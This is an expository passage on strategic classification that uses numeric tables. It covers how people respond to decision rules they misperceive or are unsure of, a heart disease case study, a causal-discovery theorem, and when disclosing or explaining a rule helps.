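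Systematic errors can also leave agents worse off. Agents who wrongly give practice half weight incur a cost of 0.625 instead of 0.5 for the same reward, and the institution gets more skilled programmers as a result. But this assumes that practice does not raise the test score. If it does, as the causal model implies, these agents gain another 0.5 on the test and end up better off than agents who ignored practice, because their false belief about the rule led them to do something that improves their score.

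### Improving and being rejected

With a cutoff, random errors do change average improvement. Suppose again that applicants can raise their scores only by paying down debt, and that everyone who ends up at 60 or above repays. The table shows how many applicants would have defaulted but instead become good borrowers, assuming one applicant at each score and σ = 4 for noisy response.

| Cutoff | New good borrowers if everyone knows the rule | New good borrowers under noisy response | How many of these get loans |
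|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 65 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 70 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

At a cutoff of 60, misperception prevents most of the improvement, because many applicants stop short or don't try. At a cutoff of 70, it causes some improvement, because a few applicants who start in the fifties think the cutoff is in the sixties and pay down enough debt to become good borrowers. None of them can afford to reach 70, so the lender rejects them all and would not learn from its loan records that they had improved.

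### Uncertainty about the rule and about causes

Efthymiou and colleagues model agents who are unsure about the rule, about how strongly their features affect one another, or about both. The agents know which features affect which, and rejected agents know how many points they fell short by.

A contribution matrix gives the total effect of effort on each feature, summed over every causal path. Suppose a clinic records exercise, weight and blood pressure, all scaled so that higher values are healthier. One unit of exercise improves weight by 0.5 and directly improves blood pressure by 0.2, and one unit of weight improves blood pressure by 0.6. The total effect of exercise on blood pressure is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5.

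| One unit of effort on | Exercise | Weight | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Blood pressure | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column shows how much each kind of effort adds to the score if the clinic's rule scores only blood pressure. When cost depends on straight-line distance, a patient who knows the rule and these effects divides effort in the proportions 0.5 : 0.6 : 1. When every unit of effort costs the same, the patient puts all of it into lowering blood pressure directly, perhaps with medication.

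Uncertain agents look for the least effort that they believe gives them at least a chosen chance of passing. If only the rule is uncertain, and agents' beliefs about its weights follow a normal distribution, this problem is convex for any agent who wants at least an even chance. Standard methods can then solve it efficiently. Efthymiou and colleagues make the same claim about agents who know the rule but not the strength of the links. Their argument requires each contribution to be normally distributed, which can fail when a causal path has more than one uncertain link. In the clinic example, exercise affects blood pressure partly through weight. The effect along that path is the product of two link strengths, and the product of two normal variables is not normal.

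They show that the problem can be non-convex, which usually makes it hard to solve, when both the rule and the links are uncertain. But their example is weak evidence that this case differs from one where only the rule is uncertain. The example has a single feature whose expected contribution is zero, so no amount of effort gives the agent a better than even chance. The problem is non-convex only for an agent who would accept worse than even odds, and for such an agent it can be non-convex even if only the rule is uncertain.

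### Why agents prefer safe features

Suppose two features are equally hard to change, and the agent expects a unit of effort on either to add 1 to the score. The agent is certain of the first feature's contribution, but their belief about the second's has a standard deviation of 0.5. If cost depends on straight-line distance, an agent who wants an 84 per cent chance of passing puts half as much effort into the second feature as into the first, and one who wants a 97.7 per cent chance puts no effort into the second.

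Efthymiou and colleagues prove that when the uncertainties about different features are unrelated, effort on a feature rises with its expected contribution and falls with the variance of that contribution. Uncertainty about the feature that affects the outcome therefore reduces improvement, even when people's beliefs are right on average.

More effort can't always compensate for uncertainty, because doubling the effort doubles both the expected gain and its standard deviation. An agent who could change only the second feature would never have more than a 97.7 per cent chance of passing. (The paper's formula for this limit uses the inverse of the normal distribution function where the function itself is needed.)

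Uncertainty can also lead people to spread their effort across features. Suppose an agent is ten points short and effort costs 1 a unit. The agent can work on two features whose contributions per unit of effort are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. For a 97.7 per cent chance of passing, the agent needs 25 units of effort on one feature but only 17.4 if they divide it equally between the two. An agent who knew that both contributions were exactly 1 would need 10 units and could put them all into one feature.

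An institution might deliberately keep its rule unclear to change how people respond. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study workers who have two tasks and know which is easier, while their employer does not. Under a transparent scheme, a worker has an incentive to concentrate on the easier task. An opaque scheme, which keeps workers unsure which task will earn more, reduces this gaming but exposes them to more risk. Ederer and colleagues identify settings where the opaque scheme is still better than any transparent one.

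### The heart disease case study

Efthymiou and colleagues apply their model to heart disease risk. A doctor would like patients to eat better, be more active, and smoke and drink less, but the classifier uses only diabetes, blood lipids, blood pressure and obesity. All eight features cause heart disease in the model, so treating one of the classifier's four features with medication is not gaming, although the doctor prefers prevention.

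The table shows how much a unit of each lifestyle change contributes when the patient expects the classifier to use only one measurement. Treating that measurement directly contributes 1. The last column gives the size of the lifestyle effort relative to all effort, measured as straight-line distance, for a patient with no uncertainty. This ratio follows from the contributions and the cost function.

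| Measurement used | Alcohol | Diet | Activity | Smoking | Relative lifestyle effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Blood lipids | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Blood pressure | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Obesity | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.80 |

A classifier can therefore encourage lifestyle changes that it never observes, provided patients know that these changes affect what it measures.

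In the simulations, patients put less effort into lifestyle relative to medication as they grow less certain about the classifier. Diet affects all four measurements, so a patient who is unsure of all four weights is especially unsure what a better diet will achieve. If each weight has a standard deviation of σ, the contribution of diet has a standard deviation of about 1.7σ, compared with σ for treating one measurement directly.

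Efthymiou and colleagues took the causal links from a survey of medical experts and based each link's strength on how far the experts agreed that it was causal. A contribution of 0.84 therefore shows strong agreement that diet matters, not how much diet changes the risk of diabetes. The results also come from simulated patients, who are assumed to know every link exactly.

### The reduction theorem when people misperceive rules

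Miller and colleagues' theorem on causal discovery holds when agents optimise only approximately, but it assumes they perceive the rule correctly. Miller and colleagues don't discuss how misperception would affect the proof, but one can check each half separately. The proof finds the direction of the causal edge between borrowing and income by using a solver to look for a rule that raises average income when people can directly change only their borrowing.

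If income causes borrowing, changing how much people borrow has no effect on their income, whatever they believe about the rule, so the solver must still report failure. This half of the proof holds as long as the penalty for other changes exceeds any reward people think they could get.

The half where borrowing causes income is less secure. The proof uses a rule that accepts only people who borrow an exact target amount. Under noisy response, each person aims for the target plus their own error η, and almost everyone misses. Missing the reward doesn't matter in itself, because improvement depends on what people borrow and not on whether the institution accepts them. But the amounts they end up borrowing must still raise average income. Using the notation of Assumption 4.1, the proof now needs

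E[W with V := h(X₋W) + η] > E[W].

If income rises linearly with borrowing, errors that average zero cancel out and the condition holds. The condition can fail if there is a best amount to borrow. Suppose income falls with the square of the distance from that amount, and people's original borrowing has variance v around it. Moving everyone to exactly the best amount would raise average income by v. With errors of variance σ², the gain is v − σ², so the proof's rule lowers average income if σ² is greater than v.

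People who know that they may be wrong would see no chance of hitting an exact amount, so they would have no reason to move. The rule would therefore have to accept a range of amounts, and the proof would need the further assumption that average income rises wherever people end up in or near that range.

A consistent error is easier to handle if the solver's information includes it. If everyone aims five units too low, the rule can set the target five units higher. But if people ignore every rule, the solver has to report failure even when borrowing causes income, and the procedure would wrongly conclude that income causes borrowing. As with a hidden common cause, a second call with the roles reversed would reveal the mistake. A rule that does raise average income still shows that borrowing affects income, even if people misunderstood the rule.

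### When explaining a rule helps

A truthful explanation can increase or reduce how much people improve, depending on the beliefs it replaces. In the second row of the first table, telling programmers that practice does not count would reduce the gain in skill from 0.5 to 0. In the last row, telling them that only practice counts would increase the gain from 0 to 1.

The same explanation can also affect groups differently. In an example from Bechavod and colleagues, each group learns about a hidden rule only from its own members, and only the second of two features affects true quality. The rule that maximises total improvement gives the features weights of −0.64 and 0.77. Group B's members differ only in the first feature, so they learn nothing about the second weight. They lower the first feature, and they also lower the second because moving both together takes them less effort. The last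 column shows the results of applying the paper's formulas to the same rule after disclosure.

| | Change in quality, rule hidden | Change in quality, rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | +2.11 | +2.05 |
| Group B | −0.16 | +0.03 |

Disclosure stops the harm to group B but slightly reduces group A's improvement. Bechavod and colleagues also prove that neither group can get worse if the institution discloses a rule whose weights equal the true effects. This is because people change their features only if their score rises by at least the cost, and under such a rule a higher score means higher quality. Bechavod and colleagues suggest that this result gives even a bank that cares mainly about accuracy a reason to be more open.

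Disclosing a rule can also change behaviour less than a well-chosen recommendation does. In *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse*, Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues (2021) consider a lender that cannot change its rule but can advise applicants to pay off debt. They assume that paying off debt makes applicants more creditworthy. Suppose a loan is worth 1, paying off the debt costs 0.5, and there is a 30 per cent chance that doing so would change the decision. Otherwise the applicant would be approved or rejected regardless.

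| What the lender tells applicants | Share who pay off debt | Average gain to applicants from responding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 |
| The exact rule | 30% | 0.15 |
| A recommendation | 60% | 0 |

The lender always recommends payment when paying would change the decision, and does so 43 per cent of the time when it would not. Applicants know this policy, so when they receive a recommendation, they know there is an even chance that paying will change the decision, which is just enough to make paying worthwhile. Harris and colleagues prove that recommendations can lead nearly everyone to take the desired action when both full disclosure and silence would lead almost nobody to take it. They also say that recommendations never leave applicants worse off on average than silence would, but applicants in the example would do better if they knew the rule.

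Simplified explanations can harm the people who rely on them. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2025) studies customers who see an approximate version of an insurer's pricing model. If the explanation suggests that a tracking device will cut the premium by $300 when the true saving is $100, a customer who pays $200 for the device loses $100. Vo and colleagues prove that such an explanation can be safe for all customers, whatever it costs them to make changes, only if it never overstates the benefit of a change that really would lower the premium. Popular explanation methods do not guarantee this.

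Their alternative is to recommend one specific change and state the exact prediction that would follow. Customers can then decline a change that would cost them more than it saves. But Vo and colleagues define harm by the prediction a person receives and what that person spends, not by the true outcome. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that opening another card account would secure a loan. The advice would be safe by this definition, even if the new account did nothing to help the applicant repay.
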